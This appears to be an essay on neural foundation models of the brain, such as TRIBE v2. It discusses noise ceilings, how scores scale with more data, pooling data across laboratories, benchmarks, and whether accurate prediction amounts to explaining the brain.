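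The correlation between one person and the rest is therefore only a lower limit on the noise ceiling, however many people take part. Maier and colleagues confirmed this in simulated data, where they knew the true ceiling, and found matching patterns in the scans of 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock*. They recommend that researchers who have only a lower limit report a range, from the raw score to the score divided by that limit, with a maximum of 1. A model that scored 0.1 on individuals, with a lower limit of 0.2, would have a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

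The noise ceiling corrects only for random variation in a recording. A change in pulse that recurs at the same point in every viewing counts as signal, so confounds may account for part of a model's score even when the score reaches the ceiling.

### What more data can buy

If TRIBE v2 misses most of the shared response, as in the example, its builders have an obvious remedy in more data. They trained it on increasing amounts of the Courtois NeuroMod recordings, and the prediction score rose log-linearly:

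score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(hours of recordings per person)

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling. The curve had not flattened even with all the available recordings. The first TRIBE showed a similar rise, and in 2023 Antonello and colleagues found logarithmic growth for models that predict brain responses to language.

Suppose a model scores 0.30 and each doubling of the data adds 0.02. Reaching 0.40 would take five doublings, or 32 times as much data. The viewers of *Friends*, who contributed about 67 hours each, would need to contribute about 2,150 hours each, equivalent to a year of full working weeks in a scanner.

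Stanford's plan for 140 hours per person is about one doubling by this measure. In total hours, it is nearly five doublings of TRIBE v2's training data, because it involves about a hundred people. The better guide depends on whether an hour from a new person helps as much as another hour from someone already in the data. d'Ascoli and colleagues' curve doesn't show this, because it varies the hours from the same four people.

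No score can rise along a straight line for ever, because it cannot pass the noise ceiling. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) describes the growth with a formula that includes a limit:

*S*(*F*) = *E* − *A* × *F*^(−*α*)

Here *F* is the amount of brain data used to fit the model, *S* is the score (no longer the signal variance), *E* is the score it approaches, and *A* and *α* are constants that vary between datasets. To halve the remaining distance to *E*, researchers need 2^(1/*α*) times as much data. On one set of recordings from electrodes on the scalp, *α* was about 0.05, so halving the distance would take about a million times as much data (2²⁰). When *α* is this small and the score is plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data, the curve is nearly impossible to tell from a straight line over any range that is practical to test.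 The lack of a plateau in TRIBE v2's results is therefore good evidence that doubling the data again will raise the score, but it is little help in estimating how high the score can go.

The largest test in animals, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. The team, which includes Tolias of the Enigma Project, used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice, made in 323 sessions. They trained models with between one million and 300 million parameters to predict neural activity from films, from other neurons and from the animal's behaviour. Adding recordings kept improving the predictions, but making the models bigger hardly helped beyond 80 million parameters. Builders of language models usually find the reverse, gaining most from larger networks because text is so plentiful.

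The gains from adding recordings were also small. When a model with five million parameters was trained on all 323 sessions instead of 8, its correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on the task of predicting a second of activity from the film and the second of activity before it. With forty times as much data, the model explained about 10% of the variance instead of 6%, without any correction for noise. Willeke and colleagues call the extra gains modest and suggest that much of the information in different neurons is redundant, so 60,000 neurons from eight mice are already enough for most of the performance. They hope that richer data will bring sudden new abilities, as some researchers believe happened with language models. So far this hope rests on the analogy, as their own models improve smoothly with more data.

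Other groups have also found diminishing returns. *iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the variance explained from 88.2% to 91.4% on one test and from 88.7% to 90.3% on another, with smaller gains after 2,000 hours. The researchers suspect that many of the extra hours repeat information already recorded from the same people, and they recommend more varied people and tasks. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) found that, for the same amount of computing, more data improved results on more tasks than a bigger model did. Both findings support collecting more data, as Stanford plans to do. They also suggest that what the volunteers do in the scanner matters a great deal.

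One encouraging result suggests that models given extra scans learn more than the quirks of a particular scanner. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), researchers adjusted a language model using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, then used it to predict signals from electrodes placed directly on the brain. The predictions again improved in proportion to the logarithm of the number of fMRI stories used. fMRI is far too slow to follow individual words, so the improvement must have come from something about language that both instruments can detect.

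### Whether recordings from different laboratories fit together

These curves treat every hour of data as equivalent. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* (2026) argues that the comparison with language models fails here. A sentence stays the same when it is copied from one website to another, but a measurement of a neuron depends on the temperature, the electrode, the filter settings and dozens of other details that laboratories choose differently and often leave out of their papers.

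The essay's author, who helped lead the Blue Brain Project's work on detailed simulations of brain tissue, gives the example of the liquid junction potential. This is a small voltage that arises where the salt solution in a glass recording pipette meets the solution around the cell. Unless researchers correct for it, it shifts the measured voltage of a neuron by 10 to 15 thousandths of a volt, which is enough to make a simulation predict the wrong firing times. Some laboratories correct for it and others don't, and many papers don't report whether the correction was made. A model trained on both kinds of recording could treat the resulting difference as a biological one.

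The essay also cites a study in which Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues accounted for such differences across thousands of published reports. The accuracy of matching new recordings to known neuron types rose from 48% to 81%. The essay's author has a stake in the remedy because he founded a company that develops a platform for sharing research data, but this result does not depend on him.

He accepts that a model can learn to correct for differences between laboratories if the recordings come with a full enough description of the methods, the laboratories' data overlap, and differences in biology do not coincide with differences in method. TRIBE v2's training data do poorly on the last condition because each of the 25 people belongs to only one dataset. A person's output layer therefore has to learn both that person's brain and that laboratory's scanner, and cannot separate the two. The descriptions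 were also incomplete. d'Ascoli and colleagues wanted to preprocess all the recordings identically, but inconsistent files and missing information made this impossible, so they made the datasets as similar as they could.

But the model works on four datasets it was not trained on, recorded in other places with other people. For fMRI of people watching films and listening to stories, imperfectly matched data are evidently good enough to be useful. This is consistent with the essay's argument, because fMRI researchers have spent over a decade agreeing on common file formats. The argument applies more strongly to the models its author expects people to want next, which would cover development, disease and the causes of brain activity. Researchers have done far less of this standardization in those areas.

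Results from recordings of individual neurons partly support him. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of activity from more than 30 monkeys and humans. The model improved movement decoding on eight tasks, but its builders doubt that more data of this kind will overcome the differences between sensors. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*, point out that most studies reporting gains from pooled sessions did not measure in detail how those gains changed as data was added.

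Eva Dyer and Blake Richards argue for scale in The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, but they too call for archives of "pooled, standardized" recordings. Their title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. The two essays disagree mainly about how much a large model can sort out by itself.

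### BrainWideBench

Dyer and Richards are also on the team that built *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well pretraining carries over from one animal to another. It uses recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that agreed in advance on the same equipment, procedures and processing, so the conditions for pooling data are nearly ideal. In every laboratory, mice turned a small wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen while probes recorded neurons in 276 brain regions. Andre and colleagues trained models on 126 mice and tested them on 13 others.

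They set three kinds of task. The first is to decode behaviour, such as licking, paw movements or the animal's choice. The second is to predict neural activity, either of neurons hidden from the model or of all the neurons over the next fifth of a second. The third is to identify which of ten broad brain regions a neuron is in from its activity. The table shows four of the pretrained models and the best result from any model trained on a single session. For neural activity, it gives the share of deviance explained, a measure like variance explained but suited to counts of nerve impulses. The region score runs from 0 to 1.

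| Model | What its pretraining rewards | Behaviour (average rank; lower is better) | Hidden neurons | Next fifth of a second | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POYO+ | Decoding behaviour | 2.53 | – | – | 0.13 |
| NDT-Stitch | Filling in missing moments | 3.58 | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.19 |
| MtM | Filling in missing neurons and moments | 4.05 | 0.191 | 0.131 | 0.16 |
| NuCLR | Finding stable features of each neuron | – | – | – | 0.65 |
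| Best single-session model | – | 3.74 | 0.176 | 0.158 | – |

Pretraining on other mice helps. POYO+ explained 68% of the deviance in licking, against 56% for the same kind of model trained on one session, and identified the animal's choice 69% of the time, against 63%. A single-session model was narrowly the best at decoding whisker movements, but a pretrained model leads every column of the table.

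A different pretrained model is best in each column, though. MtM is the best at filling in hidden neurons, but two single-session models are better at forecasting. NDT-Stitch forecasts best but is worse than a single-session model at filling in hidden neurons. POYO+, the best at behaviour, is about as accurate as random guessing at naming which of ten brain regions a neuron is in, while a simple baseline that uses only the intervals between a neuron's impulses scores 0.52. Andre and colleagues conclude that the gains depend heavily on how closely the training resembles the test, and that no current method does well at everything.

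The models for behaviour and neural activity also need some recordings from each new mouse before they can predict anything about it. Andre and colleagues first trained the models on the early part of a session and tested them on the later part, but predicting neural activity this way was so hard that they could barely tell the models apart. Probes shift in the brain over an hour or more, so a signal attributed to one neuron may later come from another. For this task, the researchers switched to alternating five-minute blocks of training and test data, so the neural activity scores in the table come from recordings made close in time to the training data.

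Andre and colleagues point out that small differences in rank mean little with only 13 test mice, one species and one task. But the gap between POYO+ and NuCLR at identifying brain regions is not small. A model can decode an animal's choices from its neurons better than any rival while having learned almost nothing about where in the brain those neurons are.

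## What it would mean to explain the brain

The title of Meta's announcement describes TRIBE v2 as a predictive model "trained to understand how the human brain processes complex stimuli". Meta trained the model only to predict brain activity accurately. Whether the training also produced understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and neuroscientists use the word for at least four different achievements.

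Prediction is the ability to tell in advance how a brain will respond under given conditions, and a prediction score measures it. Control is the ability to choose an action that produces the response one wants. Statisticians write the difference between them as

*E*[*y* | *x*] versus *E*[*y* | do(*u*)]

The left side is the average response *y* in the cases where *x* happened. The right side is the average response if someone intervenes to set *u*. The two are equal when the experimenter chooses *x*, as with a film shown in a scanner, so a model that accurately predicts responses to films could help a researcher pick one that strongly activates a particular region. The two can differ when the intervention is a drug or a magnetic pulse.

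A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does and how they are organised. A compact theory is one that a person can hold in mind and reason with. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* treats compactness as central to understanding. It calls this compression, meaning that a short description accounts for a much larger body of observations, and argues that people feel they understand something because they can run a theory of it in their heads.

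Neuroscience has at least one model that does all four. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how the voltage *V* across a nerve cell's membrane changes during an impulse:

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *I*(sodium) − *I*(potassium) − *I*(leak)

*I*(sodium) = *g* × *m*³ × *h* × (*V* − *E*)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, *I* is the current the experimenter injects, *g* is the maximum sodium conductance, *E* is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing, and *m* and *h* describe how far the sodium channels have opened and shut down. The potassium current has a similar formula with one variable, *n*. With four variables, the model predicts the shape of the impulse and describes its mechanism, in which sodium rushes in and potassium then flows out more slowly. Setting *g* to zero correctly predicts that a toxin that blocks sodium channels, such as tetrodotoxin, will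 abolish the impulse. Brain foundation models are controversial because they can predict brain activity without describing the mechanism behind it or showing what would happen if part of that mechanism were blocked.

### Ptolemy and a transformer that learned orbits

Serre and Pavlick argue that even perfect predictions would not make a model an explanation. Their example is Ptolemy's system from the second century, which placed the Earth near the centre of the cosmos and had each planet move round a small circle, or epicycle, whose own centre moved round a larger one. Astronomers used versions of it for more than a thousand years because it predicted where the planets would appear. But the planets do not move that way, so the mechanism was false.

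According to the essay on understanding in The Transmitter, Newton barely improved on Ptolemy's accuracy. His achievement was compression, since a single law covered the planets, falling apples and the tides:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

This history leaves out Johannes Kepler, who published far more accurate tables in 1627, sixty years before Newton's *Principia*. Kepler had found that the best circular orbit he could construct for Mars missed the observed positions by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He gave up circles for ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses. Accurate prediction was a step towards the explanation, but only because Kepler took a small error as a sign that the theory was wrong, when he could have added another circle to correct it.

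Keyon Vafa and colleagues recently simulated tens of millions of orbits using Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on them. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law they implied changed with the subset of data the researchers looked at. The transformer had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. One experiment can't show that no network would find the law, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The law was simple, every orbit in the training data obeyed it exactly, and the data had none of the noise of a brain scan.

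### AlphaFold

Supporters of brain foundation models often compare them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The Transmitter's essay on combining laboratories' data presents TRIBE v2 and the MICrONS mouse model as following what AlphaFold did for structural biology. In *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, also in The Transmitter, Dyer and Richards asked nine experts what prevents neuroscientists from pursuing "an AlphaFold for the brain".

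AlphaFold predicts protein shapes well enough that two of its developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its predictions also help with control, because a chemist who knows a protein's shape can design a molecule to bind to it. But AlphaFold predicts the finished shape directly from the amino acid sequence and doesn't explain how the chain folds.

AlphaFold has nevertheless helped biologists explain a great deal, because it predicts the shapes of proteins, and a protein's shape is part of a mechanism. Once biologists know the shape of an enzyme, they can work out how it binds to its target and why a mutation stops it from working. TRIBE v2 predicts changes in blood oxygen, which are data that a mechanism would have to account for. An equivalent of AlphaFold for neuroscience would predict something about the brain's parts or wiring.

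The mouse models come closer to this. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, describes recent work in which researchers related single neurons to the collective patterns a model has learned. From activity alone, they could tell fairly well which visual area a neuron came from and distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell. Serre and Pavlick accept that the MICrONS model captures some anatomy of this kind, but point out that knowing a neuron's type and connections does not explain how the circuit computes.

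### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well neuroscientists' methods work on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip has 3,510 transistors and once ran *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* (Pocket, *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*). Their simulation of it gave the state of every transistor at every moment, so they could record and predict everything it did and change whatever they liked.

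Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours. To imitate studies of brain damage, they removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. A few transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might well conclude that those parts were specialised for that one behaviour, but no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. They also found transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light, although these transistors have no special role in vision either.

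An engineer explains the chip in levels. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and memory registers, and these carry out the instructions from which programmers write a game. An adder for one binary digit, for example, takes two digits *A* and *B* and a carried digit *C*, and gives

sum = *A* XOR *B* XOR *C*

which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. Anyone can follow this without knowing what a transistor is. Jonas and Kording's analyses found real structure in the data but did not recover these levels.

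A perfect digital twin of a brain would put neuroscientists in the same position. They could predict and alter everything, but would still have to explain how the brain works. A complete list of parts and connections would not be enough, since Jonas and Kording had one too.

Part of the difficulty came from using a whole game as the behaviour, because a game uses so many of the chip's functions that most lesions break either everything or nothing. The same lesions would have been far more informative if tested with short programs that each exercise one instruction. Nobody knows what the brain's equivalent of an instruction is, but researchers with an accurate model could run thousands of narrow tests on it, more than any volunteer would complete.

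### What a mechanistic whole-brain model specifies

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a foundation model of the brain as "derived not from first principles" but from mapping pretrained AI networks onto recorded responses. Models of the kind that Bossard and colleagues review start at the other end. Their main example, by Sacha and colleagues, represents each region of the cortex as a population of excitatory neurons and a population of inhibitory ones. In simplified form, the firing rate ν(E) of the excitatory population follows

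*T* × dν(E)/d*t* = *F*(ν(E), ν(I), *P*, *W*) − ν(E)

where *T* is a short time constant, ν(I) is the firing rate of the inhibitory population and *P* is the input from other regions. *W* stands for adaptation, a kind of fatigue that builds up as neurons fire and makes them fire less. The function *F* gives the rate at which the neurons would settle under those conditions, and the modellers work it out from the properties of single neurons and synapses, including how long a synapse's effect lasts. A map of the brain's long-distance connections, the connectome, determines how strongly each region drives the others. A separate observation model then converts the simulated activity into the signal that an instrument would record.

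TRIBE v2 specifies none of this. It does not connect one region to another, because it computes the response at every vertex directly from the same list of numbers. Silencing the auditory cortex in its output would not change its predictions for the language areas. In the mechanistic model, silencing one region changes the input to the others, so Sacha and colleagues could relate changes in synapses and adaptation to whole-brain activity resembling wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep.

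The trade-off is that the model treats all the neurons in a population as alike and gives neuroscientists no information about how a viewer's brain responds to an episode of *Friends*. A good fit also doesn't establish what causes the activity. Bossard and colleagues warn that several molecular causes could produce the same whole-brain pattern.

One advantage is that other people can check the reasoning. When Bossard and colleagues rederived the equations, they found that the original derivation, which one of them had co-written, left out a term as large as some it kept. The error affects predictions about fluctuations in small populations but not the whole-brain model, which doesn't use that part of the theory. Probably no one could find a comparable mistake in TRIBE v2's weights.

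### The case that accurate models lead to explanation

On the first of the two questions that The Transmitter reported Brunton and Mineault debating, other researchers have argued that accurate models will help explain the brain. Their case comes to this:

1. Brain activity depends on so many things at once that simple models based on narrow experiments will not generalise.
2. A large model trained on varied recordings can generalise, and to do so it has to learn regularities that brains share.
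3. Researchers can find out what a model has learned, because they can inspect and alter every part of it.
4. Building accurate models is therefore a way to explain the brain.

Dyer and Richards argue in The Transmitter that no experimenter can control everything that affects neurons' activity, which depends on context, a lifetime of learning and the neurons around them. One answer is that narrow experiments have produced some of the most general ideas in neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed simple shapes to animals and found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. The resulting idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors spread to research on other senses and inspired the convolutional networks used in computer vision. Dyer and Richards could fairly reply that the early visual cortex is one of the easier parts of the brain to start with.

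Building in more biological detail has not worked well either. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European programme that aimed to simulate rodent and human brains. He blames its disappointing results partly on bad management and extravagant promises, but mostly on its reliance on computation when nobody could measure many of the details the simulations needed. He quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who wrote in a 2014 book that putting every subcellular detail into a vast simulated circuit was unlikely to reveal the underlying computations. A recent assessment in the journal *eLife* of one of the collaboration's papers called the results solid but suggested that a much smaller part of the model would have been enough. Mineault's account is a good argument for measuring before simulating,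 but it leaves open whether a network trained on the measurements will explain them.

Dyer and Richards expect scale to "uncover the principles that underlie brain function", but this hope conflicts with their appeal to Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right about brains, large models will predict best, and there will be few simple principles to uncover. His evidence also came from AI, where the aim was to build programs that perform well. Leo Breiman made a similar case to his fellow statisticians in 2001. Recht (2026) recalls in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* that Breiman wanted them to make more use of algorithms that treat the mechanism behind the data as unknown, and that many of his examples were jobs such as forecasting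 the next day's ozone. The client for such a job wants only a forecast, but a neuroscientist usually wants to know what the neurons are doing.

The idea that a model must learn what brains share has better support. Models trained on some animals help predict activity in others, and the work on cell types suggests that these models pick up biological structure that nobody labelled. But Vafa's transformer also worked across many solar systems without learning the law those systems share. Success in new cases shows that a model has found some regularity, which may not be the one that produces the data.

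Much then depends on whether researchers can extract the regularity from the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which parts of a trained network carry out which computations. Serre and Pavlick describe circuits in language models that continue a sequence or recall a fact, and directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to relations between words. Adding the "antonym" direction while a model processes "good" can make it produce "bad", and adding the "Spanish" direction gives "bueno". Serre and Pavlick therefore propose a testable hypothesis that human brains may also represent such relations as consistent shifts in patterns of activity.

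For now, these methods reveal only parts of what a network does. One group has fitted a second network to a transformer trained on mouse brain recordings, hoping to find features that a person could interpret. The essay on understanding calls it ironic that we need scientific models of our scientific models. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a wider exchange of roles, in which neuroscientists use platforms such as Brain-Score to rank models by how well they predict recordings, while machine-learning researchers look for circuits.

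In a pair of papers called *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that some neural networks already count as mechanistic models if one describes the mechanism at a suitable level of abstraction. No two people have matching neurons, so neuroscientists compare brains by looking for a systematic mapping between populations of neurons. Cao and Yamins propose holding networks to the same standard. They also think people can understand a network by knowing the task it was trained on and the constraints under which it learned, without following its millions of weights. This view draws on Yamins's idea that a hard task pushes brains and networks towards similar solutions.

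This is the most developed argument that a network can explain the brain, but in TRIBE v2 it applies only to the existing networks the model is built on. The rest of the model was trained to match fMRI recordings, which brains did not evolve to do.

### The case that they do not

Many of the same facts can support the opposite conclusion:

1. Many different mechanisms can produce the same responses.
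2. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, whatever mechanism produces them.
3. An explanation has to identify the brain's own mechanism, in terms that people can follow.
4. An accurate model is therefore not an explanation of the brain, and making it more accurate need not bring one closer.

Serre and Pavlick worry that neuroscientists risk "replacing one black box (the brain) with another", a neural network of comparable complexity. They think this would hold even for an ideal digital twin whose output no test could distinguish from a real brain's, because matching the brain's output is still only prediction. CATNIP Lab likewise holds that capturing neural activity at scale does not by itself explain how behaviour arises. Kording said in IBM's *The brain in the machine* that confusing AI systems' ability to predict with an ability to understand remains a central misconception.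 In the same article, the neuroscientist Karl Friston went further, saying that large generative models by construction "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because "to understand is to explain".

Many mechanisms can produce the same responses, which is a problem for every model, including the mechanistic ones that Bossard and colleagues review. Researchers deal with it by adding tests to rule out more candidates. Cao and Yamins expect hard tasks to rule out many of them. Current tests of brain models are not very selective, however. In the Algonauts challenge, networks with quite different designs had final scores within a few thousandths of each other.

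Networks trained only to predict sometimes learn real structure. Serre and Pavlick accept that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models write, although nobody taught them grammar. They doubt that brain models will find the brain's mechanisms in the same way, because evolution and development shaped those mechanisms step by step, and adding data and computing power to a transformer does not retrace those steps. They suggest building some of the constraints of evolution and development into networks. Their other main example is Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than classical theories did, but critics found that it sometimes did well even without a description of the task.

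There are two ways to dispute the requirement that an explanation identify the brain's own mechanism. In the podcast episode *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (Brain Inspired, 2020), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that understanding does not have to be literally true. A frictionless plane helps students understand motion although no such plane exists. On her view, a simplified and partly false model may give more understanding than the one that predicts best, so the aims of understanding and prediction can diverge as models grow. In *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, Guest and van Rooij (2026) object to making prediction the test at all. They see a computational model of the mind as a link between theory and data, and think it a mistake to demand numerical forecasts from it or to fit it to recordings as if it were a statistical summary.

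Friston's claim is too strong, because a model can help people find an explanation without being one. Takuya Ito of IBM Research told the same reporter that he sees large AI models as a tool, like a new imaging technology. Galileo used his telescope to see that Venus has a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce, but the telescope was not itself a theory of the planets. Unlike a telescope, which shows the planet, a trained network shows only what it has learned about the brain, so researchers have to check whatever they find in a real brain. King and his colleagues at Meta also say that the predictions need experimental testing.

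The two cases may be compatible, because an accurate network could fail to explain the brain and still be the quickest way to reach an explanation. Serre and Pavlick seem to hold a similar view. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that both expect self-supervised learning to transform neuroscience if scientists come to understand the models' inner workings. They also think a mechanism found in a network can be useful even if the brain works differently, because it gives experimenters a specific idea to test. The remaining disagreement is about how often a theory drawn from a network will be true of the brain. In 2025, Serre and Pavlick judged that there was limited evidence that current models had captured genuine mechanisms.

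### Borges's map

A network could also contain the right mechanism and still not help anyone understand the brain. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "On Exactitude in Science", the cartographers of an empire make a map as large as the empire that matches it point for point. Later generations find it useless and abandon it. An essay in The Transmitter on why neural foundation models work raises the worry that models of the whole brain could end the same way. It contrasts them with Newton's laws, which its author could simplify enough to explain to his nephew why pulling in his arms and legs makes him spin faster on a chair. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters may have no short description of what it does, and even if one exists, it is not clear that anyone will find it.

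The comparison does not fit TRIBE v2, because a human brain has more than half a million synapses for every parameter in the model's trained part. The model is a coarse map, and it is hard to read for a different reason: its parts do not represent anything in the brain. The Human Brain Project's simulations were much closer to the cartographers' map.

A working model can also be used for experiments, unlike a paper map. Neuroscientists could remove parts of it and run it as often as they like, which they cannot do with a person. They could also train smaller and smaller networks to imitate it and see how much they can remove before the predictions fail. A very small network that did nearly as well would be a candidate for the short description. If every reduction made the predictions much worse, that would be some evidence that no short description exists, at least for the responses in question.

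### Changing the demand

Bence Ölveczky, a biologist at Harvard, suspects that some of what the brain does cannot be explained in the traditional way. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), he describes his early work on how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In that work, he could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complicated computation into a series of simple ones. This approach did not work for the cortex and complex behaviour, and he thinks that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding as well as new methods.

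Work on causation gives this some support. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* discusses proposals by Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter, who argue that what a pattern of activity causes can depend on its meaning and on the animal's history. The same signals from the auditory cortex can have different effects in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, depending on what has happened before. A diagram of parts and connections that leaves out this history would miss the cause. A defender of mechanism could answer that the history must have left some physical trace, such as changes in the strengths of synapses, and that a complete mechanism would include it. That may be right, but the trace could be spread over so many synapses that a description of it would be too detailed to be useful, like Borges's map.

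The essay on understanding in The Transmitter takes seriously the option of giving up on understanding and settling for control. If accurate predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain and to stimulation that suppresses seizures, patients will not mind that nobody can explain why. Its author notes that the main American science funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, spend about 250 times as much as the National Endowment for the Arts, and doubts that taxpayers are paying for the beauty of theories. He still favors understanding, because compact theories carry over to new problems. Hubel and Wiesel's work helped improve computer vision, though no one funded it for that purpose. An engineer could not use Vafa's transformer to send a rocket to the moon, even though it could follow points of light across the sky.

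In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) recommends that his field adopt quietism, the philosophical practice of declining to answer certain theoretical questions, usually in the belief that nothing important depends on them. He also rejects a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, the research area that joins neuroscience and AI, as backwards. His quietism is compatible with his warning to IBM, since a scientist can keep prediction and understanding apart in practice without a general theory of either. A quietist about TRIBE v2 might set aside whether it really explains anything and ask what it predicts, what it lets people control and which of its parts correspond to something in a brain, all of which experiments can answer. Funders have less freedom to set that question aside, because they have to divide money between larger data sets and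 work on mechanisms before the experiments are done.

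## When a model predicts well for reasons the brain does not share

Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories. This is surprising because the early auditory cortex responds to sound, and these models have never processed any. Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems gives her group's explanation in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026). Words with more letters usually have more phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The language model contains information about the number of letters in each word, so a fitting procedure can use it to predict the auditory cortex's response to the sounds.

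Letter count is a confound here. If a brain region responds only to the number of phonemes, a model that only counts letters will have a prediction score of

(correlation between letters and phonemes) × (score of a model that counts phonemes)

as long as nothing else links the letters to the recording. If the two counts correlated at 0.9, the letter-counting model would score 90% as high as the correct one. Nobody could tell from the score alone that it was the wrong model.

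### Removing the letters

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), Oota, Çelik, Toneva and colleagues measured how much such features contribute. They used fMRI recordings of six people who listened to stories from *The Moth* and also read them one word at a time, with each word shown for as long as the narrator took to say it. This gave about two hours of training data for listening and two for reading, plus a ten-minute story for testing. They compared three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper).

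Let *W* be a model's internal representation of a story, with one row for each two-second scan, and let *L* be the feature to remove, such as the number of letters in each scan. A regression finds the weights *θ* that bring *Lθ* as close as possible to *W*. The researchers then subtract:

residual = *W* − *Lθ*

Oota and colleagues fitted one encoding model with *W* and another with the residual, and measured the feature's contribution by the drop in score. The subtraction removes only linear traces of the feature, which they consider sufficient because their encoding model is also linear.

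For brain activity recorded while people listened, removing the letter count lowered the text models' scores in the early auditory regions by more than 30%, and removing the word count lowered them by more than 25%. Oota and colleagues attribute almost all of the text models' success in these regions to low-level features of the text. Toneva makes a stronger claim in her essay, writing that when her group located and disturbed a text model's knowledge of word length, its ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished". No single feature has so large an effect on text models in that region in the 2023 results. The closest case is in the early visual regions during reading, where removing the letter count from BERT lowered the score by 80–100%, which makes sense because longer words cover more of the screen.

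In the language regions, the same test affected text models much less. Removing the letter count from BERT lowered its score there by at most 20%, so BERT must be predicting those regions from something else, which could include meaning. Speech models, by contrast, fell to chance in the language regions after the removal, though they kept a good part of their score in the early auditory regions. Oota and colleagues concluded that the speech models had predicted activity in the language regions without representing the meaning those regions process.

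A large drop in a model's prediction score after a feature is removed can overstate the feature's importance, because the removal also takes out whatever is correlated with it. When Oota and colleagues removed diphones (pairs of adjacent speech sounds) from BERT, its score in the language regions fell by 20–40%, although BERT has no access to sound. They suspect that diphones partly identify short, common words, so removing them also removed information about those words.

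Toneva says her group caught the error in the auditory case only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They knew it should not respond to spelling, so a good score from a text model looked suspicious. In a region whose function is unknown, the same score might look like a discovery. Removing features one at a time does not solve this problem, because researchers can only remove the confounds they have thought of.

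Oota and colleagues did not test TRIBE v2, so their numbers apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because TRIBE v2 also uses a language model's features and learned partly from *Moth* stories. Its text input sums over the words in each half-second, so the total probably grows with the number of words, which would make the rate of speech easy to pick up. TRIBE v2 also receives the soundtrack, so it doesn't need letters to predict the auditory cortex. The confound is more of a problem for anyone who uses the model to work out what a region does. When text predicts a region well, the longer context of the text input already makes it hard to tell whether the region is processing meaning, and the rate of speech is another possible reason for the match.

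### Why ties are hard to interpret

Researchers can reject a model if they know it relies on a confound. They have less basis for choosing between models when several different ones predict equally well and none has an obvious flaw. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with fMRI recordings of the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Using 62 pictures of objects, they checked whether pairs of pictures that produced similar responses in the brain also did so in the network. All nine designs did well after training and fitting. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which hundreds of models score within 0.1 of each other at predicting high-level visual cortex.

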